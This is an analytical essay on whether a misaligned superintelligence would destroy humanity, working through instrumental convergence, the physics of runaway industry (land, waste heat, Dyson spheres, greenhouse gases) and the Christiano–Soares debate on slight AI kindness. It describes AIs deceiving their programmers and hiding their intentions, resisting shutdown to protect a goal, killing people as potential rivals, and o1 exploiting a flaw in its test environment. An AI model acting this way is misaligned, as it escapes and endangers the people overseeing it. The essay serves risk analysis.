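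Other obvious limits can fail similarly. An agent that cares only about its home planet might still gather resources from space to defend the planet, or to build computers that work out how to use it better. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from expanding either. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that gives less weight to resources it will gain in a million years will also give correspondingly less weight to what it must give up to get them.

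Omohundro considered a chess robot that wants only to increase an internal count of its victories. It could change the count directly and never play again, much as rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for pleasure and ignored food. Even then, resetting the count or cutting the robot's power would interfere with its goal, so it might want to prevent people from doing either.

Some limits do work. Gallow's example is an AI that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world would only make you wait longer, so it goes to the shop. Every detour counts against its goal, just as each computer counted against the calculating AI's goal by a millionth of a right answer. But the penalty has to cover what people care about. If it counts only what the agent pays, the agent can steal computers without penalty.

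Developers could also tell an agent to treat every plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success as equally good. The agent would then have no preference between using one computer and taking a thousand, as long as both plans met that threshold. Its choice would depend on how it searched for plans, and a search that usually found simple ones first might be safe in practice. A fixed limit on resources would be more reliable, as long as the agent could not get around it or hand the job to an agent without one.

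Bounded goals are therefore a serious answer to premise 3, because they remove the incentive to keep acquiring resources. But developers can't write a goal directly into the systems they train, and companies and governments often have open-ended aims. A company that wants as much profit as possible, for example, has a reason to want an AI whose goal has no limit.

### Accepting the incentive but not the conclusion

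Caplan accepted Yudkowsky's account of instrumental convergence, in which an AI that wanted paperclips would try to gain control of resources, persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and hide its real thoughts until it was nearly certain of winning. His entire reply was "Agree". But he rejected the next step, that AI might become much more capable than people, perhaps very quickly. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about this.

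Caplan also called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He thought Yudkowsky needed to claim that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously unpleasant. Caplan found this plausible only because governments would make such AIs on purpose, and that didn't scare him more than unpleasant governments already do.

One of Caplan's readers pointed out that if nearly any paperclip-like goal leads to deception and taking resources, someone could create a dangerous AI by accident, without a malicious government. Yudkowsky asked Caplan which part of the argument he rejected. Did he think that a paperclip maximiser would be safe even if it were smarter than people, that it would never become much smarter, or that nobody would build one by accident? Caplan's original answers fit the second and third options best. He can accept that such an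 AI would have an incentive to take resources and still not worry if AIs are too weak to act on it, but his position then depends on a forecast about their capabilities.

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, defends a forecast of that kind. He too accepts instrumental convergence for the sake of argument, including the claim that an AI would want to become more intelligent, but doubts that it could do so explosively. Bostrom's 2014 book had treated the speed of improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving further:

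d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

If effort *O* grows in proportion to intelligence *I* while difficulty *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate, because an AI twice as intelligent puts twice the effort into problems that are twice as hard.

Benthall then asks how an AI could get better at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. It could calculate more accurately until it makes no errors, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but he argues that it has no intelligent way to choose these without learning from data. To improve further, it needs faster hardware and more informative data, both of which it has to get from the outside world.

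His point about assumptions seems too strong. Human researchers have learnt from experience which designs learn well, and an AI could use the same kind of evidence to design its successor. But even if he is right, his argument counts only against a sudden rise in intelligence, and it makes premise 3 more plausible. An AI that can't become more intelligent just by thinking has more use for the outside world. It needs more hardware and data, so it has a reason to acquire them and has to compete with whoever is already using them.

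### The possibility of a different niche

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested in 1998 that superintelligent machines might not compete with people at all. Responding to Vinge's essay, he objected to the assumption that an AI would take control of everything people care about controlling. Very intelligent beings may have neither the desire nor the ability to run other people's lives; Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Superintelligent machines might similarly occupy a niche that people hardly use. Much of human life could then go on as before, and people might even benefit from the machines, as they do from the mould that makes penicillin.

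A reader of Caplan's post quoted a similar argument from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber expected very intelligent AIs to be mostly interested in one another, just as people are mostly interested in people. He said that humans are much smarter than ants but haven't exterminated them, and that all the ants still weigh about as much as all the people. The reader added that an indifferent AI might ignore us and move into space, where conditions would suit it better.

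But two groups can share a niche without taking any interest in each other, because sharing a niche depends on what they use. People building a motorway may not care about the ants in its path, but they need the same land. Bacteria do well partly because they can live on things that people have no use for, and people still kill the ones that get in their way. Nielsen's suggestion works best for an AI with narrow needs. Bostrom expected a superintelligence with mature technology to be able to turn ordinary matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, and its niche would then overlap with that of every living thing.

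The suggestion is more plausible because nearly all the matter and energy in the universe is outside Earth. Bostrom thought a single self-copying probe could start colonising a large part of the observable universe, so an AI would not have to fight people for most of what it wanted. But the AI could use distant resources without giving up nearby ones, and it would have to build the first probe on Earth.

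## How the use of resources could end human life

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use up the planet in pursuit of something else. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI. The physical part of their prediction is Premise 5, that taking resources on the scale an AI would want makes Earth unlivable, and simple arithmetic can test much of it.

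People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures and pressures within a narrow range, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) infers from this that most possible future states of Earth would kill us, so an AI that transformed the planet unstoppably would probably kill us too, unless someone took care to prevent it. The list of needs is sound, but the inference has the same weakness as the bare counting argument about goals, because it treats the future Earth as if it were picked at random. Industry changes the present Earth in particular ways, some of them far more dangerous than others.

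### Land and food

An AI could take the fields that feed people and use them for solar panels, factories and data centres. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 2×10¹³ watts. At the top of the atmosphere, Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons. Panels that turned a fifth of that into electricity would need 290,000 square kilometres to match present energy use, which is roughly the area of Italy, or 0.2 per cent of the world's land.

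Nobody would starve because of that. But if an AI's industry started at this size and kept doubling, its panels would cover an eighth of all land after six doublings, more than the world's cropland takes up today. After nine doublings they would cover all of it. The last doubling would take as much land as all the earlier growth combined, so half the land could still be free shortly before the panels covered all of it. Real panels would need more land than these figures suggest, because clouds block much of the light.

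An AI would probably build in sunny deserts before it built on farmland, and people with enough electricity could grow some food indoors. Losing the farmland would kill billions, but it would kill everyone only if the AI's industry grew to hundreds of times the size of today's and survivors couldn't get any of its electricity.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. This heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have put into the air, so it hardly matters yet. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated what would happen if waste heat kept growing.

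Earth's temperature settles where the planet radiates as much energy as it receives, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Earth absorbs about *A* = 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If industry adds *Q* watts from a source such as nuclear fusion, the new temperature is

*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/*A*)^¼.

Absorbed sunlight is 6,000 times present energy use. Since 2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192, industrial heat would equal absorbed sunlight after about twelve and a half doublings. The bracket would then be 2, whose fourth root is 1.19, and the average temperature would be 342 kelvin, or 69 °C. One more doubling would bring it to 106 °C. The danger points in this table come from Balbi and Lingam, and the other figures from the formula:

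| Average warming | Industrial heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from today | Danger point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 9% | 500 | 9 | Rapid warming could collapse biodiversity worldwide |
| 12 °C | 18% | 1,100 | 10 | Heat stress makes large areas unlivable for humans and most other mammals |
| 42 °C | 72% | 4,300 | 12 | Earth could start losing much of its water |
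| 54 °C | 100% | 6,000 | 12.6 | |

World energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At that rate it doubles every 41 years, and industrial heat would take about five centuries to match the heat from sunlight. An industry of machines that build more machines could grow much faster. If it started at the present size and doubled every year, it would reach that level in about twelve and a half years. In the scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as The Spectator describes it, tiny fusion-powered generators copy themselves every hour. An industry that doubled every hour would take about twelve and a half hours, if it could find the fuel and materials.

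The formula gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle. The oceans would delay the warming, probably by decades for the deep water. But the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, so Balbi and Lingam treat its results as underestimates. More efficient machines would not help much either, because cutting waste heat to a tenth would allow only three and a third more doublings.

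Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. But dark panels absorb light that Earth now reflects. If perfectly black panels covered all of Earth, they would collect 1.7×10¹⁷ watts and warm the planet by about 27 °C.

An AI looking after its own machines would have some reason to limit the heat, but at a level far too high for people. Computers need cooling, and no heat engine can turn more than 1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot of its heat into work. For a power station with a boiler at 800 kelvin, that limit is 64 per cent when the surroundings are at 288 kelvin and 57 per cent when they are at 342. The hotter climate would kill everyone outdoors but reduce the station's possible output by only about a tenth.

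### Sunlight

An AI could also collect sunlight before it reached Earth. The usual design is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives Earth's share of the Sun's light as 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, to discuss how much an AI would give up by sparing us. An AI that captured all of the Sun's output would therefore collect about two billion times what falls on Earth, or 4×10²⁶ watts.

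Soares predicts in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere would freeze over. By the fourth-power law, losing a tenth of its sunlight would cool Earth by 7 or 8 °C, more than the last ice age did. Losing half would bring the average temperature to about −31 °C. A complete sphere of solar collectors might not freeze Earth quite as he suggests, because the collectors would give off their heat as infrared radiation, some of which would reach Earth. But plants can't grow in infrared light, so the food would still run out.

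Humanity's present energy use would have to double 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output. If an industry on Earth went through even a third of those doublings, it would make the planet too hot for people long before it built a Dyson sphere that blocked their sunlight. Blocked sunlight is therefore mainly a danger from an AI that moves into space early, though optimists hope that this kind of AI would leave us alone.

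### The air

Changing the atmosphere is the route that needs the least industry. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a small team that tried to work out how AI could kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people would move as far as the poles to survive. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable.

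An AI would gain nothing from releasing those gases unless it wanted people dead, and Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, says extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That conclusion covers only the three threats the team examined (nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate-altering gases), not an industry a thousand times larger than ours. The claim that such gases would be released only on purpose is also less certain for an industry of that size, since chip factories already use some very potent greenhouse gases and could leak them.

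Oxygen is much less likely to run out. Energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and about 26 billion tonnes of that was oxygen from the air. The atmosphere holds around 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. At the present rate, burning fuel would take tens of thousands of years to use it up, and the fuel would run out first. An AI might remove oxygen on purpose, perhaps to stop its machines from rusting, but it would be very unlikely to use it all up through neglect alone.

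### Atoms

An AI would have much more use for the places where people live than for the atoms in their bodies. Eight billion human bodies weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass, and contain no element that an AI couldn't get in far greater quantities from air, rock or seawater. Yudkowsky's memorable line that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else is therefore weak if taken literally.

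Soares makes a better case that an AI would burn living things for fuel. He recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. Burning all life would therefore yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and only once. Soares replies that a completely indifferent AI would still do it if the energy gained exceeded the energy spent on harvesting. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, called the gain a rounding error, and Soares's own estimate supports him. Christiano thought it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate, which he also considered more important than a Dyson sphere.

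Taking the whole planet apart would come last. Pulling Earth's matter away against its own gravity takes at least 2×10³² joules. The sunlight Earth absorbs would supply that much energy in about 60 million years, while the Sun's entire output would supply it in a week. An AI able to do this would already have had the means to kill everyone in several other ways.

### Species that human industry wiped out

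PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* points out that humans have destroyed the habitats of many animals they didn't hate. The Xerces blue butterfly lived only on the coastal dunes of San Francisco and died out in the 1940s, after the city had spread over them. The Yangtze river dolphin vanished early this century from a river full of ships, dams and fishing gear. These animals are a better comparison for extinction caused by an indifferent AI than the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction for its fur. People sometimes hunted the dolphin too, but its final decline was mainly a side effect of their other uses of the river.

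Rats, crows and ants thrive around people because they can live almost anywhere and eat almost anything. The Xerces blue butterfly needed one kind of habitat and died out when it lost it. Humans are more like rats, though we breed more slowly. We live on every continent and can change our diet, clothes and shelter. Species tend to die out from neglect when they lose their whole range, and ours covers most of the planet's land.

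Human industry has so far stayed within limits that many other species can stand, because the people who build factories and cities need breathable air, drinkable water and tolerable temperatures themselves. An AI's machines would not need these things, so we wouldn't have the protection from them that animals have had from us.

Some species survive alongside a far more powerful one because they are useful to it, as bees are to humans. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* adds that Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Such arrangements last only while both sides gain, so one between humans and an AI would depend on whether the AI needed human labour. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and he thinks the remaining horses are there because some people like having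 them around.

### When neglect would be enough

For neglect alone to kill everyone, AI-run industry would have to grow, on Earth, to hundreds or thousands of times the size of all industry today, be beyond human control, and outpace people's efforts to adapt. Extinction probably requires the upper end of that range. Warming of 6 °C might wreck most ecosystems but would leave cooler regions where people could live. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population, so the damage would also have to reach people in sealed shelters with their own power and food.

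Speed matters most while people can still respond. If warming were gradual over five centuries, a society in charge of its own affairs could limit its energy use or move industry off the planet. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that once people had lost control, an AI would have no need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to pursue its goals. Slow growth would give people time to adapt, but they would need land, materials and power to do so, and an AI in control could take those as well.

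*TASRA* (2023) contains a fictional example of people losing control without a battle. Companies automate their managers, then their engineers and finally everyone else, because firms that keep human workers can't compete. Mining, construction, transport, energy and manufacturing companies end up trading mostly with one another. Life improves for years. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies are by then using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Nobody in the story wants humans dead, and no single machine takes over. A story is not evidence that this will happen, and in this one people fail to agree on action for a long time. The loss of oxygen is also doubtful, for the reasons above. But the story shows how ordinary competition could produce the uncontrolled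 industry that extinction through neglect would require.

### Whether an AI would go to space instead

Solar collectors in space could receive sunlight uninterrupted by night, and getting them there takes little energy in principle. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity needs about 63 million joules, less than the energy in two kilograms of petrol, though real rockets use many times more.

An AI that moved into space would still have to start from the factories on Earth. The damage it did before leaving would depend on how much industry it needed to build the first machines that could run on sunlight and material from asteroids. If a few rockets carrying self-copying equipment were enough, it could leave after hardly any growth on Earth, but if industry had to expand a thousandfold to make that equipment, people might be dead before the first launch.

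An AI's early move into space would protect people only if growth on Earth then stopped, and an indifferent AI could keep using both Earth and space. Space would be a better place for its industry once Earth became crowded and hot. But judging by the figures for power stations, machines could probably keep operating on Earth long after it became unsuitable for people.

### Killing people who are in the way

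An AI could also kill people on purpose without hating them. Soares argues that people who can build one superintelligence might build another, which could seriously rival the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent that. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) also notes that people might object to changes in their environment that they could survive, which would give an AI a reason to get rid of them before they interfered. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether AI will cause extinction, and suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to settle the question.

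An AI that killed people because they were potential rivals would still be indifferent to their welfare, but it would have to notice them, predict what they might do, and plan against them. Road builders, by contrast, can destroy an anthill without noticing the ants. The AI would not need a vast industry, because a designed pathogen or a few hundred million tonnes of gas might be enough. It would also act early, while people were still dangerous. Vermeer's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident offers little reassurance, because an AI could intend extinction merely as a means to something else.

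Christiano thinks only a fairly weak AI would have a strong motive to kill humans for its own safety. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He considers extinction through pure neglect less likely than three alternatives: a war between AIs in which each grabs resources to win, killings by a weak AI during a takeover, and an AI with preferences that conflict with human survival. In a war, growing a few days faster could win one side a much larger share of everything, so neither side could easily delay growth to protect the climate. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

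*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone and about a 4 per cent chance that an AI does so because it wants people dead or changed beyond recognition. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, it gives a further 5 per cent chance that the takeover itself does. These are guesses, and the post describes itself as low-effort, but most of the extinction risk it estimates comes from industrial expansion destroying human habitat.

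An AI's motive for killing people pre-emptively would weaken before the last person died. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Scattered survivors without chip factories or power stations could not build a rival superintelligence, at least for a long time, so an AI that killed only to protect itself could leave them alone. Their survival would then depend on how much of Earth the AI used.

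## Whether a superintelligence would spare humans because it costs little

Earth is tiny, so an AI with the rest of the universe to use could leave it alone and lose almost nothing. How reassuring this is depends on two quantities. Let *c* be the share of its own goals that the AI would lose by leaving humans alive on a habitable Earth. Let *w* be the weight it gives human survival for its own sake, on the same scale. If *w* is 0.01, the AI would give up as much as a hundredth of everything else it could achieve to keep people alive.

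Call the value of everything else *V*. If the AI takes Earth, it gets *V*. If it spares people, it gets (1 − *c*)*V* + *wV*. Sparing them is the better choice when

*w* > *c*.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that *c* may be extremely small. They expect *w* to be even smaller, or to apply to something other than living people.

### What Earth is worth to an AI

Earth intercepts only about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a very slight concern for humans could be enough to save it. If an AI's only other goal were to collect solar power, and it had already enclosed the rest of the Sun, it would still leave a gap for Earth as long as it gave humans a billionth of the weight it gave that goal.

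In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano converted small fractions of humanity's resources into money. A trillionth is about $100 a year for the whole world. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth would be equivalent to $45,000 a year, roughly one salary. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. He pointed out that people would pay far more than a trillionth of their resources for all sorts of causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

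People could also live on much less sunlight than Earth now receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Even if growing their food wasted 99 per cent of the light, they would need only about a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

However, an AI might want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that computers need mass and energy. An AI confined to the Solar System would give up a great deal by leaving the Sun whole, while one that could spread through the galaxy would give up only one star in a hundred billion or more. Either AI could also use the Sun and keep people alive under lamps.

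### What raises the price

For an AI that planned to expand beyond the Solar System, losing time would matter more than losing sunlight. To keep Earth livable, it would have to build more slowly here at first, and meanwhile the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of reach. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thought that the very fast progress Soares expects would shorten it to days or hours. Galaxies move out of reach over something like ten billion years, so a month's delay would lose the AI very roughly one hundred-billionth of everything it could ever use.

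The same delay would matter much more to an impatient AI. If it valued results 1 per cent less for every year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08 per cent of their value, nearly a hundred million times as much. Competition could make the loss larger still. If two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one pauses its growth for three days to protect people, its rival's industry ends up 7 per cent larger and its own share of the total falls from 50 to 48.3 per cent.

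Living people might also interfere. If they had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's plans, perhaps by building the rival superintelligence that Soares worries about, the expected loss would be over 2,000 times what the AI would lose by leaving them the sunlight. A powerful AI could use few resources to reduce that chance, for instance by giving every human several superintelligent guards. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that the guards need not use much more energy than the human does. A weak AI in the middle of a takeover has no such guards, so sparing humans is riskiest early on.

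This table compares the prices, using Christiano's conversion into a world economy of $100 trillion a year:

| What sparing people costs the AI | Share of its goals | Same share of the world economy, per year |
|---|---|---|
| A month's delay, for a patient AI | about 10⁻¹¹ | $1,000 |
| Earth's sunlight, for an AI that stays in the Solar System | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ | $45,000 |
| A one-in-a-million risk that people ruin its plans | 10⁻⁶ | $100 million |
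| A month's delay, for an AI that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year | 8×10⁻⁴ | $80 billion |
| Three days' delay in a race with one equal rival | 3.5×10⁻² | $3.5 trillion |

A very slight concern would cover the first two prices. Only a substantial one would cover the last two.

### A weight of exactly zero

Strict indifference means that *w* is exactly zero, so the AI would not pay even a cent for human survival, let alone $45,000 a year.

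In 2024, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compared a superintelligence to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune, but Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he is rich. He is also very unlikely to send it by accident. If he spent $77 at a time on randomly chosen things, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are many more than three billion things to buy.

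Yudkowsky was answering people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is large. He is right that an AI would still need a reason to spare us, even though the Solar System's size means it would give up little by doing so.

A superintelligence that didn't want more energy would need no reason to spare humans, because *c* would be zero. Yudkowsky replied that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He expects the AIs that companies do want to be relentless. He cited OpenAI's o1, which had to break into some software as a security test. The software had failed to start, so o1 found a second flaw in the test system, started the software itself and had it print the answer. He added that even a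 lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that wasn't lazy. The o1 example shows persistence at a task, which is much weaker than wanting a whole star's energy, but his point about commercial incentives doesn't depend on it.

Soares's essay has the same limited aim. After Christiano objected, Soares added an opening line to clarify that he was explaining why a *truly indifferent* AI would destroy all life from Earth. He said repeatedly in the comments that this alone doesn't show that we will probably die, and that the case for expecting indifference is made elsewhere. Christiano called that case "really the crux of the issue". If an AI gains so little by killing people, its behaviour will depend on whatever slight preferences it has about them. Those preferences could also be hostile, and an AI that even slightly preferred people dead would kill them even if it gained nothing else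 by doing so.

### Christiano's case for slight kindness

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints a long argument on this point between Christiano, Soares and others. Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would devote to helping weaker existing agents get what they want. He thought that humans collectively devote well over a millionth of theirs. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. If so, they expected an AI to be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

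He thinks slight kindness is easy to acquire because preferences are messy. Suppose a mind has a thousand separate drives, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including some regard for existing creatures. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and a drive that governed a thousandth of the AI's resources would be far more than enough to spare humans. Such slight kindness would take up so few resources that training would hardly select against it. Developers also train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the models for seeming kind.

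Yudkowsky's contrary view, as Christiano summarised it, is that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of debts and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that a list of ten causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds will be shaped by causes of their own, and a quantity with many independent causes tends to vary less than one with a single cause. This is right if the causes are independent. But several on Yudkowsky's list come from evolving in small groups of rough equals, so an AI would lack all of those together.

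Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly stupid, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often reduces the AI's reward during that training, the kindness will eventually disappear. The OpenAI agents of 2026 are a reason to take this argument seriously, because they would have failed their tests if they had respected other people's computers.

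Soares argued that language models that seem to care about people aren't evidence against his view, because predicting how a caring person sounds is different from caring. He thought that even a model that did care would care about things that accompany human welfare only in ordinary conditions, and that a superintelligence would create conditions where the two no longer occur together. This is a fair warning about superintelligence, but it gives no reason to assume that one would give humans zero weight. GPT-4o's choices between human lives were indefensible, but they implied some positive value for every life. Christiano could see the chance that an AI would be slightly kind falling to 50 per cent, but not to 10 per cent.

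Human kindness is also less reliable than its average suggests. A species can be more than kind enough on average to make a small sacrifice and still fail to make it. Americans let the Xerces blue butterfly die out in the 1940s, though saving it would have taken only a few sand dunes, a trivial share of what they owned.

### Caring about people without keeping them

Soares doubts that an AI with a slight concern for humans would care about them in the right way. He renamed Christiano's kindness "pseudokindness" and listed ways for it to go wrong. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, leaving only the most careful wishers alive and well. It might satisfy a baby's preferences but not necessarily let the baby grow up. It might prefer improved copies to the originals. Soares compared this with people who decide to preserve the wilderness but also to rid it of suffering, and end up with something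 quite unlike the original.

His objection adds a third quantity to the inequality. Suppose the AI could use the resources that keep people alive to build a substitute, such as puppets that enjoy its company more, and that this would satisfy its concern to degree *v*. It will spare real people only if *w* is greater than both *c* and *v*, so if *v* is greater than *w*, it won't spare them even when *c* is zero.

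Soares made the more general case in *Niceness is unnatural*. He argued that human niceness is full of particular details, and that it arose because it indirectly helped our ancestors reproduce, which other traits could have done instead. A very different mind that filled in those details differently would probably have something we wouldn't recognise as niceness.

Christiano asked his readers to imagine humans meeting a weaker species that could talk. If its members hated the help humans offered, most people would try a different kind of help. To avoid murdering the creatures, people wouldn't need a complete theory of what they ultimately wanted. Soares was more worried about help that nobody hates. People might approve of every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they could make their current philosophy permanent.

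The exchange changed Soares's view a little. He said it had made him more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them, and that Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. He wasn't sure whether he was more than 90 per cent confident in his own view.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, thought kindness to existing creatures might not survive much reflection. He argued that someone from an earlier age might find it harsh that we do nothing for the gods in the sky, but we do nothing because we have stopped believing that "gods" describes anything, not because we have become crueller. A superintelligence might likewise drop the idea of respecting what existing weak agents prefer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought this implied that humans too would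 choose human extinction if they reflected for long enough, and found that implausible. The comparison with gods is also poor, because the gods never existed, while humans would still exist and object to dying however an AI described them.

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, suggested that the simplest version of pseudokindness is not to interfere. An AI that left people alone in their own surroundings would not have to work out what they really wanted, which avoids most of Soares's cases. Many of those cases also end with people altered or miserable but still alive, so they are better evidence that the future would be bad than that humans would not survive.

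### Whether a tiny concern would last

Competition among AIs might eliminate their concern for humans. Eli Tyre, who also contributed to the discussion, expects AIs to build further AIs, with those best at seizing resources leaving the most successors. After many generations, a small concern for humans could disappear unless the AIs learnt to coordinate first. Greenblatt replied that competition wouldn't select against an AI with long-term aims, because it could do whatever competition required now and act on its concern later. But people could die in the meantime if the oceans boiled, and Greenblatt accepts that in an all-out race an AI with a concern of a millionth or a billionth might be unable to spare the resources to save them. He is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before the race reached that point.

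A contributor called ryan_b argued that an AI would probably use more resources just considering how much sunlight to leave than the sunlight was worth. This is hard to believe, because Earth receives thousands of times more energy from the Sun than humanity uses, so an AI could think about the matter at great length and still gain by taking the light. For the same reason, an AI that wanted to spare people would have more than enough energy to work out how.

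### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt published *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) during the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is an 85 per cent chance that they will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would offer them something in return. He puts the chance that a small motive fails at 20 per cent, because the AIs might be impatient, be locked in a race, or never get round to it. Together, these estimates give about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

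He then allows a 30 per cent chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive to spare humans, enough to use more than a thousandth of their resources on it, which would overcome most of those obstacles. Some AIs might also not want to expand rapidly. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including his 15 per cent chance of extinction.

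An AI's slight concern for humans does little to prevent deaths from other causes. If an AI needed to kill people to win power, sparing them would mean giving up far more than a billionth of its goals. After including killings during the takeover and AIs that actively want people dead or transformed, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half of everyone now alive to die. He counts only deaths that a takeover causes within 300 years. He considers changing someone beyond recognition without their consent to be death, but not copying a willing person's mind into a computer.

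The 85 per cent figure matters most. A reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He gave about 1 per cent to preferences left over from training, because he thought that developers who managed to instil real care for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing 85 per cent with 12.5 in Greenblatt's calculation raises the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The two agree about the physics and most of the economics, but they disagree about what preferences an AI would keep from training, which nobody has measured in a system able to take over the world.

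### Reasons that need no concern

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if that served its other goals. If the benefit is worth a share *b* of those goals, the condition becomes *w* + *b* > *c*, and *b*, like *w*, needs to be only about a billionth. Human labour is one possible source of this benefit, and Max More's argument about the human economy relies on it. Other sources would remain even if human labour were worthless.

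One commenter on Soares's essay suggested that a rogue AI might value the information evolution has recorded in living things more than the energy it could get by burning them. The reply was that an alien that wanted as much information as possible from you would probably restrain you and scan you destructively. It would leave people free only if it were curious about how they behave without restrictions and couldn't simulate them well enough to find out. An AI that valued this information would have a good reason not to destroy people before it had studied them, but a weaker reason to keep them afterwards.

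Humans might survive even if only one of many AIs cared about them, because that AI could compensate the others for sparing us. If sparing humanity required a billionth of all resources, an AI that controlled a thousandth of them could compensate all the others with a millionth of its share. But another of Soares's commenters pointed out that AIs dividing up the world could forget to include humans in the negotiations.

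An AI that expected to meet aliens could also store human minds, or living humans, in case the aliens wanted to buy them. Some aliens might care about humans even if the average alien didn't. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them. The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt considered aliens the most likely source of protection, but put the chance at only 5 to 10 per cent. The aliens would have to care about losing humans in particular, rather than being equally content with a trillion happy beings of some other kind.

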